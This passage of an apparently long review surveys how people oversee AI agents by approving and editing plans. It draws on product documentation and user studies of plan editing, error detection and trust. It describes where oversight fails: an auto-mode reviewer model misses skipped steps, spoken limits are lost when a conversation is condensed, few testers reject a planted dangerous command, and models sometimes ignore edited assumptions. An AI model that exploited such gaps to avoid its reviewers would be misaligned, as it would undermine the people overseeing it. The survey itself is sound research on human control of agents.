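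Approving a plan also lifts the restrictions of Claude Code's plan mode. If the user then chooses auto mode, a second model reviews the agent's actions and blocks any that go beyond the user's request or look dangerous, according to Anthropic's documentation. That could stop an agent from deleting the database, but the second model is unlikely to notice a missing backup, because a skipped step produces no action to review.

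Limits that the user states in conversation can also be lost. If a user writes "don't push", the second model treats this as a reason to block any attempt to upload the code. But it finds the limit by rereading the conversation each time, so the limit can disappear when the software condenses a long conversation. For a firm guarantee, Anthropic recommends a deny rule, a setting that blocks the action in every mode. An operator who adds a prohibition to a plan would be wise to set up a deny rule as well.

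A plan can be approved without anyone reading it. Google's *Reviewing plans & giving feedback* explains that Jules, Google's coding agent, shows its plan and waits for comments, but eventually approves the plan itself if the user leaves the page. Since January 2026, a second agent has criticized and improved plans that no person reviews. Google's *Introducing the Planning Critic for Auto-Approved Plans* (2026) reports that this reduced task failures by 9.5%. This suggests that reviewing plans can improve results even when the user has no control over the review.

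Research assistants offer a similar choice before they start searching. Google's *Use Deep Research in Gemini Apps* describes an "Edit plan" button, and its *Gemini Deep Research agent* says reviewing the plan gives developers control over the direction of the research. OpenAI's *Deep research in ChatGPT* says users can change the plan beforehand and interrupt the research later. They can also restrict the search to a list of websites through a separate setting. Software can enforce that list, but a line in the plan such as "use only government sources" depends on the model following it.

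Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives the best public figure on how people use plan approval. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval, but only 3% of its requests to carry out individual actions. The two rates aren't directly comparable, since most individual actions are routine and people who ask for a plan presumably intend to read it. Users also reject plans to ask for changes, so many of the rejections are probably requests for revisions, not refusals. Even so, the 39% figure is good evidence that many users don't approve plans without reading them.

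Having people approve each action as an agent works seems a weak safeguard. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers rejected it, but they were working in a test environment and had no project of their own to protect.

A high rejection rate shows that people try to steer agents through plans, but not that the agents follow the revised plans. Anthropic's training course on plan mode suggests that companies should track how often the finished code matches the approved plan. No company appears to have published that figure, or how often users edit a plan before approving it.

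## Studies of people who edit plans

In most of the experiments so far, researchers or their software chose the edits. When people edit a plan themselves, they first have to notice a problem and work out how to fix it.

### Six everyday tasks

He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025) ran the largest study of this kind, *Plan-Then-Execute*. They recruited 347 people online to work with an agent on six everyday tasks in a simulation, and analyzed the results of 248 of them, excluding the rest for reasons such as failed attention checks. The agent ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, which is very weak by current standards. The agent wrote a numbered plan and then turned each main step into exactly one action, such as booking a flight.

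The participants were in four groups. One group could only watch. Another could edit the plan by adding, deleting, rewriting or splitting steps. A third group couldn't change the plan but could check each action before it ran, then approve it, send feedback or specify a different action. The last group could do both. Everyone earned a 5 pence bonus for each good plan and each correct result.

He and colleagues chose three tasks with flawed plans:

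- **Currency exchange.** The task was to buy euros and then sell dollars. The plan put both transactions under one main step, so the agent carried out only the first.
- **Credit card payment.** The plan had no step for finding the full card number from its last five digits.
- **TV repair.** The plan ended with a step to notify the user, but the agent had no action that matched it and could book the repair twice instead.

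The plans for setting alarms, booking flights and arranging a trip to Japan were good. These are the percentages of correct results:

| Task | Plan | Watch only | Check actions | Edit plan | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Currency exchange | Flawed | 0 | 0 | 10 | 13 |
| Credit card payment | Flawed | 78 | 72 | 66 | 75 |
| TV repair | Flawed | 44 | 42 | 36 | 52 |
| Alarms | Good | 95 | 89 | 75 | 82 |
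| Flights | Good | 98 | 91 | 92 | 90 |
| Trip to Japan | Good | 6 | 23 | 3 | 22 |
| Average | | 54 | 53 | 47 | 56 |

Letting people edit the plan didn't clearly help or hurt overall, since the differences between the averages could be due to chance. Editing had a statistically significant effect on only two tasks. It raised success on the currency exchange task from 0% to between 10% and 13%, and lowered success on the alarms task from 95% or 89% to 75% or 82%.

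### Trusting good and bad plans alike

Before the agent acted, He and colleagues asked every participant whether they trusted the plan to produce a correct outcome. Participants scored 1 for calibrated trust if they trusted a plan that the researchers graded 5 out of 5 or distrusted one with a lower grade, and 0 otherwise. The average score was about 0.50 in all four groups, but it was between 0.75 and 0.97 on the good plans and between 0.03 and 0.27 on the flawed ones.

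Someone who trusted every plan without reading it would also score 0.50, because half the plans were good. Most participants behaved much like this. Among those who couldn't edit, 79% to 97% trusted each flawed plan and 81% to 97% trusted each good one.

The scoring isn't entirely fair to them, because they were asked about the outcome but scored on whether the plan was sound. The credit card plan had a flaw, but the agent still got the right result 78% of the time when nobody intervened, so people who trusted the plan were usually right about the outcome and still scored 0. People who trusted the plan for Japan scored 1, although the agent nearly always chose the wrong itinerary. The currency plan is a clearer case of misplaced trust, because it never worked without an edit, and 80% to 89% of the people who couldn't edit it trusted it.

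The flaw was easier to see after the agent had acted. Among people who could only watch, 11% distrusted the currency plan, but 48% distrusted the result, when it was too late for anyone to change the plan.

### Why editing made plans worse

The average grade was 3.8 for the original plans, 3.6 after people edited them, and 3.7 in the group that also checked actions. Three of the six plans already had the top grade, so edits could not raise their grades. All three got worse, by 0.2 to 0.7 points on average. The grades for the credit card and TV plans also fell slightly.

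Only the currency plan improved, with its average score rising from 2.0 to 2.3 or 2.4. A complete repair would have added 3 points, so the gain suggests that about one person in eight or ten fully repaired the plan, which fits the success rate of 10% to 13%. In the earlier calculation of net gain, an operator who repaired only one bad plan in ten did slightly more harm than good.

People used the delete button 394 times, more than the add and split buttons combined. Deleting a step also removed everything nested under it, and a plan needed all its details to get the top grade. The alarm plan, for example, set a 7:30 alarm for every weekday, canceled it for Thursday and then set a new one for Thursday evening. Anyone who deleted the cancellation as unnecessary would leave two alarms on Thursday.

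Edits that made plans worse seem to explain the lower success on the alarm task. When He and colleagues left out those cases, success was 94% and 88%, almost the same as without editing. These figures help identify the cause, but they aren't a fair estimate of what editing achieves, because they exclude the editors' mistakes and keep their repairs. The researchers had also excluded four people who each produced more than three low-quality plans, so even the main results may slightly understate the harm.

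A better model would change some of these results. GPT-3.5-turbo failed about a third of the time even with a top-graded plan, usually because it got the details of an action wrong or couldn't produce a valid action. Current models would probably avoid most of those failures, and an agent that could take several actions per step wouldn't have the currency flaw. But I see less reason to expect people to stop trusting tidy plans, and the remaining flaws in a better model's plans may be harder to spot.

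### Felt control and measured control

Some other studies look more favorable to editing, largely because they measured how much control people felt they had rather than whether their edits worked as intended.

Kazemitabaar, Williams and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Steering and Verification in AI-Assisted Data Analysis with Interactive Task Decomposition*, built two tools for analyzing data with GPT-4 Turbo. Phasewise shows its assumptions about the data, then a plan for the whole task, then the code, and the user can edit each part before the next one appears. Stepwise splits the task into small steps and shows assumptions and code for each, which the user can also edit. They compared both tools with a chat assistant that tried to solve the whole task at once and that users could steer only by sending follow-up messages.

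Eighteen people with Python experience did two tasks with each tool. The researchers designed the tasks so that all three tools would fail without help. In one task, the user wanted a list of the most popular Korean dramas with a single genre, but the model counted "Unknown" as a genre and didn't remove extreme values from the vote counts. If a participant said they were done but an error remained, the experimenter could give a hint.

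| | Chat | Phasewise | Stepwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfinished tasks, out of 36 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Hints needed | 13 | 10 | 8 |
| Average time for finished tasks | 9 min 3 s | 10 min 58 s | 9 min 48 s |

People felt significantly more in control with both editable tools, and found it easier to check the work and fix mistakes. But time and the number of hints didn't differ significantly, and too few tasks were left unfinished to compare. People also didn't find it significantly easier to steer the editable tools toward the solution they wanted, which is surprising if they really had more control.

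The study could easily have missed a modest benefit. Nearly all participants finished nearly all the tasks, which left little room for completion rates to improve. Participants also talked aloud as they worked, which makes the times less reliable.

Besides lacking an editable plan, chat users couldn't edit the code or ask side questions about it, and many were frustrated that they couldn't correct a line themselves. Being able to edit code might therefore explain much of the difference in how much control people felt.

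Kazemitabaar and colleagues say that future work should measure actual control. They noticed that the model sometimes appeared to ignore edited assumptions, perhaps because a small change is easy to miss in a long prompt. Changing an early step also erased any edits to later steps, so some people avoided going back.

The results still suggest that human involvement helps in general. The tools had failed every trial run without human help, and people using them finished 101 of 108 tasks, though with some hints. But people did about as well with the chat assistant, where a follow-up message was usually enough to fix a mistake once someone had noticed it.

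### When both versions can be edited

Pang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Interactive Reasoning*, made a fairer comparison because people could edit the reasoning in both versions. Their tool, Hippo, divides DeepSeek-R1's reasoning into a tree of short topics and pauses at some of them to ask the user for information. The baseline version showed the reasoning as plain text. Sixteen people tried both on personal dilemmas, such as whether to confront a friend who keeps eating their food.

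On a 7-point scale, people rated control at 4.19 on average with plain text and 5.75 with Hippo. With Hippo, they also reported being more aware of the model's assumptions and more confident about their decision. Their satisfaction with the answer and their caution when reading it didn't differ significantly between the two.

The statement about control was "I could easily control the intermediate reasoning steps". It was about how easy the reasoning was to change, so someone could agree with it even if the answer never reflected their changes. The dilemmas also had no right answers, so Pang and colleagues couldn't measure accuracy or tell whether the extra confidence was justified.

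Some of the input seems to have affected the answer. One participant told Hippo that the friend tended to "gaslight a little", and the answer included advice for that situation. However, the same detail might have had the same effect if it had been in the original question.

People seldom edited the reasoning unless Hippo prompted them for input. With plain text, only four of the 16 participants added their own experiences or opinions, and one knew they could edit the text but didn't know where to start. Asking an operator a specific question may be a better way to get information than providing editable text.

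*How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System* (He, Kim and colleagues, 2026) also gave every participant an editable plan. (Zeyu He led this study, and Gaole He led *Plan-Then-Execute*.) The plans are diagrams, and each box is a step for an agent that specializes in code, math, search or common sense. In the simpler version, people could edit the boxes by hand or describe changes to the whole plan in words. The full version, AMBIPOM, also let them describe changes to selected steps or have the model split and merge steps.

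Thirteen people from one research lab answered four questions with each version, starting from plans that could contain errors:

| | Simpler version | AMBIPOM |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 71.2% | 63.5% |
| Completeness of final plan (out of 3) | 2.90 | 2.81 |
| Minutes per question | 8.2 | 8.3 |
| Mental effort of editing the diagram (out of 7) | 4.4 | 3.9 |
| Diagram edits matched intentions (out of 7) | 6.4 | 6.2 |

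The difference in correct answers, four questions out of 52, is too small to show that the extra features did harm. The features made editing feel easier but did not appear to improve the results. The study can't show whether editing helps, because nobody worked without it.

People also checked less as they got tired. Sessions lasted 70 to 171 minutes, and participants who had inspected intermediate results early in a session later accepted answers that merely looked plausible. An operator who approves plans all day could easily do the same.

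Participants also sometimes misjudged the risk. One compared having the model revise the whole plan to "rolling a dice", and worried that it would ruin the plan. In a separate test without participants, He, Kim and colleagues damaged correct plans and gave the model instructions for repairing them. When the model revised the whole plan, it left 97% to 100% of the other steps unchanged. On math problems, plans repaired this way gave the right answer 84% of the time, compared with 54.5% when the model saw only the selected steps.

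Some of that fear may still be reasonable. The instructions for revising the whole plan named the exact steps to change, but a tired user might make a much vaguer request.

### A planner that carries out every edit

In all these systems, a language model carries out at least part of the plan. *A Natural Language Copilot for Interactive Plan Space Exploration*, a short 2026 workshop paper by Horn and Gnad, describes a system that instead leaves the planning to a symbolic planner, which is ordinary software that uses explicit rules to find valid sequences of actions. They tested the system on Blocksworld, a standard toy problem about stacking blocks.

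The user can require or forbid an action at a particular step. If P is the set of all valid plans up to a chosen length, requiring action a leaves

{π ∈ P : a occurs in π},

and forbidding it leaves the other plans in P. The planner then either returns a plan from the remaining set or reports that there isn't one. It can't ignore the restriction, and it can't return an invalid plan to satisfy it.

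The original tool, PlanPilot, needs commands such as `+~occurs(action((stack,a,b)),4)`. Horn and Gnad's version, PlanCopilot, has a language model translate ordinary requests into these commands and explain the planner's output. Ten people, nearly all of whom had never heard of this kind of planning, did the same 12 tasks with both tools. On average, they solved all 12 in 16 minutes with PlanCopilot and 9.5 in 45 minutes with PlanPilot.

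Half of them used PlanCopilot first and half used PlanPilot first, so practice can't explain the difference. With their first tool, the PlanCopilot group averaged 20 minutes and the PlanPilot group averaged 52.

Both tools used the same planner, so the study measures the benefit of plain language, not exact execution. People failed tasks with PlanPilot because of syntax errors and crashes. To measure what the planner adds, a third group would need to ask a language model the same questions without the planner. Horn and Gnad call this the most important experiment to add.

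The study shows that people can use an exact planner without learning its commands. The remaining errors occurred when the model translated between people and the planner. When one person switched to German, the model confused removing a requirement with forbidding the action. A planner will carry out a wrong command just as reliably. In another case, the model reported a number that didn't match the planner's output.

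The study tested ten volunteers on one toy problem, Blocksworld, so it can't show how well this would work elsewhere. A few rules fully describe Blocksworld, but nobody has a comparable set for fixing a calendar program. Horn and Gnad had also given the model step-by-step recipes for the kinds of questions in the tasks, so it might do worse with unfamiliar requests. And because the tasks asked people to analyze and restrict sets of plans, they don't show whether people would choose restrictions that improve a real plan.

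### When involvement helps

An edit can improve the result when the plan is flawed, the operator can see the flaw and the edit reaches execution.

The currency plan had a serious flaw that one click could fix, but few people noticed it. Its step "Conduct foreign exchange transactions" listed both the purchase and the sale. This made sense in plain English and was a mistake only because the software allowed one action per main step. The tutorial had explained this rule, but most people forgot it or didn't apply it, so they could read the plan without understanding how the agent would use it.

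The Phasewise tool can list sample values from each column of the data, which made the "Unknown" genre much easier to spot. One participant saw "Unknown" in the list and immediately changed the assumption about genres.

As models improve, more of their plans will be like the alarm plan, which people could only make worse. In a study by He, Kim and colleagues, three models wrote plans for the same 200 questions. GPT-3.5 Turbo produced 67 faulty or unreadable plans, GPT-4o-mini produced 28 and GPT-5-mini only 5. A person who repaired all 5 of GPT-5-mini's bad plans but spoiled 3% of its 195 good ones, or about 6, would do slightly more harm than good. The questions were fairly simple, though, and models would presumably produce more faulty plans on harder tasks.

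AMBIPOM's design makes a person's edits to the plan more likely to affect execution. Each agent receives its own step and the inputs for it, but not the original question, so it can't bypass the plan by answering the question directly. But this means the plan has to include everything the agents need. People spent about eight minutes on each question, such as how many chapters a *Harry Potter* book has on average.

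The best reason to edit a plan may be to add knowledge the model lacks, but none of the studies that measured accuracy tested this. Their task descriptions and data contained what participants needed, so participants had no private knowledge to add, unlike the operator in the calendar example. Hippo's users did add facts about their own lives, but there was no right answer to compare the results with.

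### Editing plans and checking actions

*Plan-Then-Execute* also shows which errors each kind of involvement can fix. The plan for the trip to Japan was good, but the agent usually picked the wrong itinerary while carrying it out. Editing the plan didn't help. Checking the actions raised success from 6% to 23% among people who didn't edit the plan, and from 3% to 22% among those who did. For the currency exchange, checking actions without editing the plan didn't help, because the agent never proposed the missing sale and people couldn't add an action.

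He and colleagues conclude that checking actions brings more consistent benefits than editing plans. That seems fair for the trip, but across all tasks, people who only checked actions averaged almost the same as people who did neither, 53% compared with 54%. People who did both averaged 56%, compared with 47% for people who only edited, perhaps because checking let them catch some of the damage from their own edits. But these two groups were different people, and the group that did both had slightly better edited plans before any actions ran.

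Editing plans and checking actions both took effort. Editing increased mental demand, time pressure and frustration, while checking mainly affected effort and how well people thought they had done. Each also made people less confident about the stage they worked on. People readily trusted flawed plans, so lower confidence might have helped, but their trust didn't become better calibrated. The group that did both took longer, and the researchers paid them for 10 minutes beyond the expected 30. Reading the 12-line plan for the alarms may well have taken longer than setting the alarms by hand.

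When people disagreed with an action, they specified a replacement themselves 445 times and sent the agent feedback 254 times. The software ran each replacement exactly as written, so specifying one gave people the most direct control they had in the study.

The two data-analysis tools differ in a similar way. Phasewise shows a plan for the whole task before any code runs, while Stepwise lets people check the result of each piece before moving on to the next. People felt significantly more overwhelmed with Phasewise than with the chat assistant. With Stepwise, several people wanted to know what was coming next.

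Many participants wanted to see a result before they edited anything. One person using the data-analysis tools preferred to "see the result first and then trim it", and three of the 13 people in the AMBIPOM study usually ran the plan early to find out what was wrong. This makes sense, because many more people distrusted the currency exchange after seeing the outcome.

A trial run is safe only if someone can undo it or run it in a simulation. He and colleagues suggest showing each step of the plan alongside the agent's predicted action. For the currency exchange, people would have seen a single purchase of euros beside a step that listed two transactions, while they could still split the step.

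## Studies of whether people understand and can check plans

In *Plan-Then-Execute*, most people never noticed that the currency plan was flawed, so they had no reason to repair it. Other studies look more closely at how well people understand and check plans before any repair. Participants look for mistakes in a plan or a piece of reasoning, choose between plans, or predict what a model will do, usually without editing anything.

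### Four ways to measure understanding

Researchers have used four kinds of measure:

- Preference is which plan or format people choose.
- Felt clarity is how easy people say it was to follow.
- Error detection is how often people notice a mistake and find the step that contains it. False alarms, where people report a mistake in sound text, count against them.
- Prediction is how well people can tell what the model will do.

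Detecting errors and predicting outputs matter most for control. An operator can't repair a plan without finding what is wrong with it, and one who sees mistakes in good plans will probably make some of them worse. The operator also has to predict which change will produce the output they want.

Whether people read a plan at all may depend on whether they like it and find it clear. But people can like a plan and find it clear while missing a mistake in it. Bhambri and colleagues mainly collected ratings of perceived clarity.

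### Planted mistakes in six formats

Lim and colleagues made the most direct comparison between plans and plain step-by-step text. They had GPT-5 solve the same problems in six formats: plain step-by-step reasoning; Plan-and-Solve, in which the model wrote a plan and then carried it out; Least-to-Most, in which it answered a list of sub-questions; a direct answer; several chains of thought with a majority vote; and a stored template that the model adapted to the problem.

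The study used 27 of 140 problems, the ones GPT-5 got right in every format, so that people would compare the formats and not the answers. The error test used nine of these problems, with a wrong calculation or a false premise planted in some of the solutions. Each of the 50 participants saw one problem in all six formats, some with an error and some without, and either marked the wrong step or chose "No error" or "I cannot determine".

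| | Plain steps | Plan-and-Solve | Least-to-Most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen as most helpful overall | 11 of 50 (22%) | 13 of 50 (26%) | 11 of 50 (22%) |
| Ease of understanding (out of 5) | 4.12 | 3.62 | 3.28 |
| Noticed the planted mistake | 22 of 24 (91.7%) | 23 of 24 (95.8%) | 24 of 26 (92.3%) |
| Marked the right step, among those who marked one | 21 of 22 (95.5%) | 12 of 21 (57.1%) | 19 of 21 (90.5%) |
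| False alarms on sound solutions | 2 of 26 (7.7%) | 5 of 26 (19.2%) | 5 of 24 (20.8%) |

People noticed mistakes about equally often in all three formats, but with Plan-and-Solve they often blamed the wrong step. Least-to-Most also splits a problem into parts, and people located its mistakes nearly as well as those in plain text, so splitting a problem this way can't by itself explain the result. One possible cause is that Plan-and-Solve states each step twice, first in the plan and then in the working, which could give readers two places to mark for a single mistake.

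The planted mistakes may also have been unclear. None of the 12 people who marked the right step in a Plan-and-Solve solution chose the right type of mistake, compared with 10 of 21 for plain text. Each of these two formats had only six solutions with a planted mistake, so one or two confusing ones could explain much of the gap.

Lim and colleagues report no significance tests. A standard exact test on the location counts gives p = 0.004 for plain text against Plan-and-Solve. That would be strong evidence if it were the only comparison, but it is weaker because six formats allow 15 pairwise comparisons. The false-alarm counts for the same two formats differ by three responses, and the votes for the most helpful format differ by two, so chance could easily explain either difference.

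Lim and colleagues conclude that people prefer formats that make checking harder. People did poorly at locating errors in the Plan-and-Solve format, which gives this some support, but its two-vote lead is little evidence that people prefer it. In this study, people also detected errors best in plain text, the format they rated easiest to understand.

The test was probably easier than an operator's job because participants saw the same problem six times and could compare a flawed solution with a sound one. They were also students in courses taught by the lead investigator, so they may be more comfortable with technical text than most people.

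Even so, the counts give a rough idea of how often plans must be wrong before editing pays. Suppose an operator repairs every mistake they locate, spoils every sound plan they flag, and works with a model that follows every edit. In the earlier formula, the net gain is then zero when

q = h / (d + h),

where q is the share of plans that are wrong, d is the share of mistakes the operator locates and h is the false-alarm rate. For plain text, d is 21/24 and h is 2/26, so editing pays once more than 8% of plans are wrong. The threshold is 22% for Least-to-Most and 28% for Plan-and-Solve. A few responses make a large difference here. With three fewer false alarms, the threshold for Plan-and-Solve would fall to 13%.

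### Missing steps and confident wording

Lim and colleagues planted false statements, but plans often fail because they leave something out. The credit card plan in *Plan-Then-Execute*, for example, had no step for finding the full card number. *Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025) included omissions in a study of 800 people. Each person saw a picture, a short moral scenario and a model's reasoning about whether the behavior was acceptable, then said whether the reasoning contained an error.

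| Reasoning | Reported an error | Trust in the model (out of 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | 15.5% | 3.23 |
| Missing a step | 39.4% | 2.86 |
| With an invented detail | 66.3% | 2.22 |
| With a contradiction | 69.0% | 2.33 |

A missing step raised the rate of error reports by only 24 percentage points, less than half as much as a contradiction did. This makes sense because a reader can check each written step against the question but has to know what belongs in the reasoning to notice a gap. Unfortunately, omissions were also the most common type of error Park and colleagues found in reasoning from six models.

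Phrases such as "without doubt" lowered people's odds of reporting an error by about 39% compared with neutral wording, but hardly changed their trust ratings. A survey that measured only trust would have missed this effect.

People who trusted the model more tended to agree with its verdict (a correlation of 0.82) and to report fewer errors (−0.45). Park and colleagues suggest that people who agree with a verdict examine the reasoning less. But everyone answered the question about errors first, so finding an error could also have made people less inclined to agree with the verdict or trust the model.

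The researchers chose moral judgments because these are hard to check independently, and they describe them as a worst case. An operator reading a plan for a software repair can look at the code or run tests, which should make some omissions easier to catch.

### Displays that make checking easier

Better presentation can help people a good deal in checking a model's reasoning. In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (Runtao Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), 125 undergraduates checked solutions to school math problems. Each student saw ten solutions in one of four displays and marked the wrong step in any solution they rejected.

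The baseline was ordinary text, and the three alternatives were text in colored blocks, lines of simple code with the current value of each variable, and a diagram with arrows between quantities. All three alternatives showed the problem next to the solution, summarized its numbers, used the same color for a quantity wherever it appeared, and had buttons for moving through the steps.

| Display | Judged the solution correctly | Found the wrong step | Seconds per solution |
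|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 73.5% | 66.1% | 64.7 |
| Interactive text | 80.6% | 79.3% | 59.5 |
| Interactive code | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60.1 |
| Interactive diagram | 85.6% | 85.2% | 57.9 |

The first column of results is weak evidence. Nine of the ten solutions were wrong, so a student who rejected everything without reading would have scored 90%, better than any group. A display that only made students more suspicious would raise the score. Each student also saw only one correct solution, which is too few to measure false alarms well.

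The second column is more convincing because solutions had four to seven steps, so guessing would find the wrong step 14% to 25% of the time. The diagram's lead of 19 points is large, and all three interactive displays did significantly better than ordinary text. Individual displays did not differ significantly in time. Zhou and colleagues print the same overall test statistic for accuracy, location and time, which is almost certainly a copying error, but they also report separate comparisons between the displays.

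These results don't contradict the ones for Plan-and-Solve, because Lim and colleagues compared texts from different prompts, while Zhou and colleagues displayed the same steps in different ways. A plan adds text to read, but a display that puts a step next to the numbers it uses saves the reader from searching for them. Zhou and colleagues tested all these features together, so we don't know which of them helped.

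The two studies also used different kinds of "plain text". Lim and colleagues numbered the steps, and their participants located 21 of 24 planted mistakes. Students in the other study read ordinary text and found only about two-thirds. That difference is about as large as the one between ordinary text and the diagram, so the layout, the problems and the choice of mistakes may matter as much as the format.

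Studies of other displays have mostly shown that people like them. In *ReTrace* (2025), participants found visual summaries of long reasoning clearer than the raw text. They judged 17 of 18 answers correctly with the raw text and 16 or 17 with the summaries, but the questions were so easy that accuracy had little room to improve.

Chen, Sritharan and colleagues (2026), in *When the Chain Breaks*, present a tool that searches the web for evidence about factual claims, uses a logic solver to check whether each step follows from earlier ones, and marks suspect steps for the user. They judged its usefulness largely from case studies and interviews with 16 people. Such a tool could help with long texts, but users would need to recognize when it flags a sound step or misses a bad one, and interviews can't measure that ability well.

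### Explanations that tell people what to think

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Human Trust in LLM-Based Planners*, tested whether explanations help people judge plans. Thirty people read plans for a robot that moves balls between rooms and decided whether to accept each one. Half of GPT-4o's plans were wrong. On average, people judged 1.52 out of two plans correctly without an explanation (76%) and 1.76 with one (88%), a statistically significant rise.

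However, each explanation included an accurate verdict on the plan, for instance that it was wrong because the robot never moved the fourth ball. The researchers wrote these explanations by hand, and people read them before deciding. Without explanations, people decided before they learned whether the plan worked. The experiment therefore mainly shows that people usually accept an accurate verdict, though surprisingly they still made the wrong decision 12% of the time. Explanations from the model that wrote the plan could be wrong in the same way as the plan.

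Explanations made little difference to trust, which depended much more on whether the plans worked. Before learning the outcome, people rated their trust in a symbolic planner that was always right at 5.68 out of 7, and their trust in GPT-4o at 3.97.

In another version, people chose one of two lines in the plan and GPT-4o rewrote everything from there. On average, they judged 1.38 of two plans correctly, and their trust afterward was 4.45, compared with 3.85 for the basic version. Neither accuracy nor trust differed significantly from the basic version. Chen and colleagues suggest that a chance to revise a plan could make people trust it too much. People also had very little control over the revision, since they could choose where it started but not what changed.

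A better test is whether an explanation leads to a better plan. In *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation* (2026), participants chose goals for a parent's afternoon. Each goal was worth points, and participants tried to get the highest total that a single plan could achieve. Explanations showed which goals conflicted. People had to use the explanations to make their own choices, and the points measured how good those choices were. The study had no group without explanations because an earlier study had already found that explaining conflicts worked better than giving no explanation.

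Explanations can also persuade people of things that are false. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) measures this as

false trust = (wrong answers judged correct) / (all answers judged correct).

In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, people who read a model's reasoning judged 64.5% of its answers correct, and 41.9% of those were wrong. This false trust rate was 43.6% with a summary of the reasoning, and lowest when people saw arguments both for and against the answer. Each group had only 25 people, so small differences between the rates mean little. Still, showing both sides would be easy to try with plans. Software could show the operator the strongest reason to reject a plan next to the plan itself.

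An operator who knows something the model doesn't may also give that knowledge too little weight. In *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (2025), participants learned that an AI adviser lacked information about personality fit, which was crucial to the decision. They still agreed with the adviser 77.3% of the time when it showed no reasoning, and showing extensive reasoning raised this slightly, to 81.7%. Some of that agreement may have been correct.

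### Choosing the better of two plans

Sometimes an operator only has to pick the more promising plan, rather than look for a particular mistake. Balepur, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *A Good Plan is Hard to Find*, tested how well people do this. Four language models wrote plans for 300 math and trivia questions, two plans per question, and people then followed these plans to answer the questions.

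The 126 participants first chose which of two plans they thought would help them more. Software then randomly assigned them one of the two and showed it one step at a time, along with a calculator or a web search. Participants made 4,388 attempts in total.

Working out which plan was better is harder than it sounds. Nobody could try both plans for a question, because they might already know the answer the second time. If stronger participants happened to get one plan more often, that plan would look better than it was. Balepur and colleagues dealt with this by using item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates people's skill and the difficulty of each task together:

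P(correct) = σ(γᵢ(θⱼ − βᵢ)).

Here θⱼ is the skill of person j, βᵢ is the difficulty of a question with a particular plan, and γᵢ is how strongly success depends on skill. As before, σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1.

Suppose γ is 1 and a person with skill 1 uses a plan that makes the difficulty 0. Their chance of success is σ(1), or 73%. A person with skill 2 has the same chance with a worse plan that makes the difficulty 1. The method can identify the second plan as worse because that person's results on other questions show their greater skill, whereas average scores would rate the plans equally. Both plans are for the same question, so any difference in difficulty (β) comes from the plans. The full version also accounts for how quickly people reached correct answers.

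The plan that most people preferred was the more helpful one for 52.0% of math questions and 55.7% of trivia questions, where guessing would give 50%. When asked which plan would help people more, GPT-4o was right slightly more often, for 58.7% of math questions and 56.3% of trivia questions.

These figures may make people look worse at judging plans than they are. Each plan had only about seven attempts, so the estimate of which one was better must often be wrong. If it were right 70% of the time, even a perfect judge would match it only 70% of the time. A second result does not depend on that estimate. Because software assigned the plans at random, Balepur and colleagues could compare people who got the plan they had chosen with people who got the other one. The two groups had about the same accuracy and speed.

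One basketball question shows why the choice is hard. A player scores 345 points in 15 games, averaging 4 free throws and 5 two-point shots per game. How many three-point shots does she average per game? One plan adds up the points for the whole season before dividing. The other starts with the average of 23 points per game, subtracts 4 points for free throws and 10 for two-point shots, and divides the remaining 9 by 3 to get 3. Most people preferred the first plan, but only 30% of those who used it got the right answer, while everyone who used the second did.

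Both plans are valid, so checking them for errors wouldn't have shown which was better. Balepur and colleagues examined 100 failed attempts with the least helpful plans and found that most failures came from carrying out a correct step badly.

The paper also reports that plans generally helped. People who followed one were usually faster and more accurate than people who wrote their own, but participants chose whether to write a plan, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. GPT-4o also usually did better with a plan than without one.

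The most relevant results for an operator come from a GPT-4o agent that carried out the same plans. People preferred the plan that worked better for the agent on 55.3% of math questions and 49.0% of trivia questions. This comparison is a little unfair, because people were choosing plans for their own use. But even the plan that worked better for people was also better for the agent on only 57.3% of math questions and 62.7% of trivia questions. A person who tests a plan by following it may therefore learn little about how well an agent will do with it.

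### Predicting what the model will do

To steer a model through its plan, an operator has to predict how the model will respond to a change in the plan. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) describes the two main tests researchers use to measure prediction. In forward prediction, a person sees a question and an explanation and predicts the model's answer. In counterfactual prediction, the person also sees the model's original answer, then predicts its answer to a different question. Testing whether people can predict the effect of editing a plan requires a variation on the second test, where the plan changes and the question stays the same.

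People can often guess a model's answer without any explanation. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) describes an experiment that accounts for this by collecting people's predictions before and after they see the explanation. Some researchers, including Hase and Potts, save time by having a language model make the predictions instead of people. But *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* warns that the predicting model can bypass the explanation, so an explanation could look useful even when that model hadn't used it.

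Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, came closest to testing predictions about edits. They deleted one sentence from a model's reasoning, kept the others, and had the model write the next sentence again. Sentence c influences a later sentence t if

M(q, s₁, …, sₜ₋₁) ≉ M(q, s₁, …, sₜ₋₁ without s_c),

where q is the question, M gives the next sentence the model writes, and ≉ means that the two sentences differ in meaning. Another language model judged the difference.

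In one example, James runs three 60-meter sprints three times a week, and the question is how far he runs in total. The model's reasoning eventually reaches the sentence "Each sprint is 60 meters." Participants had to choose which of four earlier sentences, if deleted, would have changed it:

- A remarks that James is doing sprints.
- B restates the numbers in the problem, including the 60 meters.
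- C is "Hmm, let me break this down step by step."
- D is "First, let's understand the components here."

The right answer is C, although B looks like the obvious choice. Without C, the model began the next sentence with "So first, maybe I should find". Deleting B made no real difference, presumably because the question also gives the distance.

Eighty people answered 50 questions like this and were right 29.0% of the time on average, where guessing would give 25%. The best score was 48%. Everyone was given the beginning of the replacement sentence as a hint, and the top scorers earned a bonus. Neither a technical background nor extra time helped. On the 25 questions where at least half of participants chose the same answer, that answer was right only 40% of the time.

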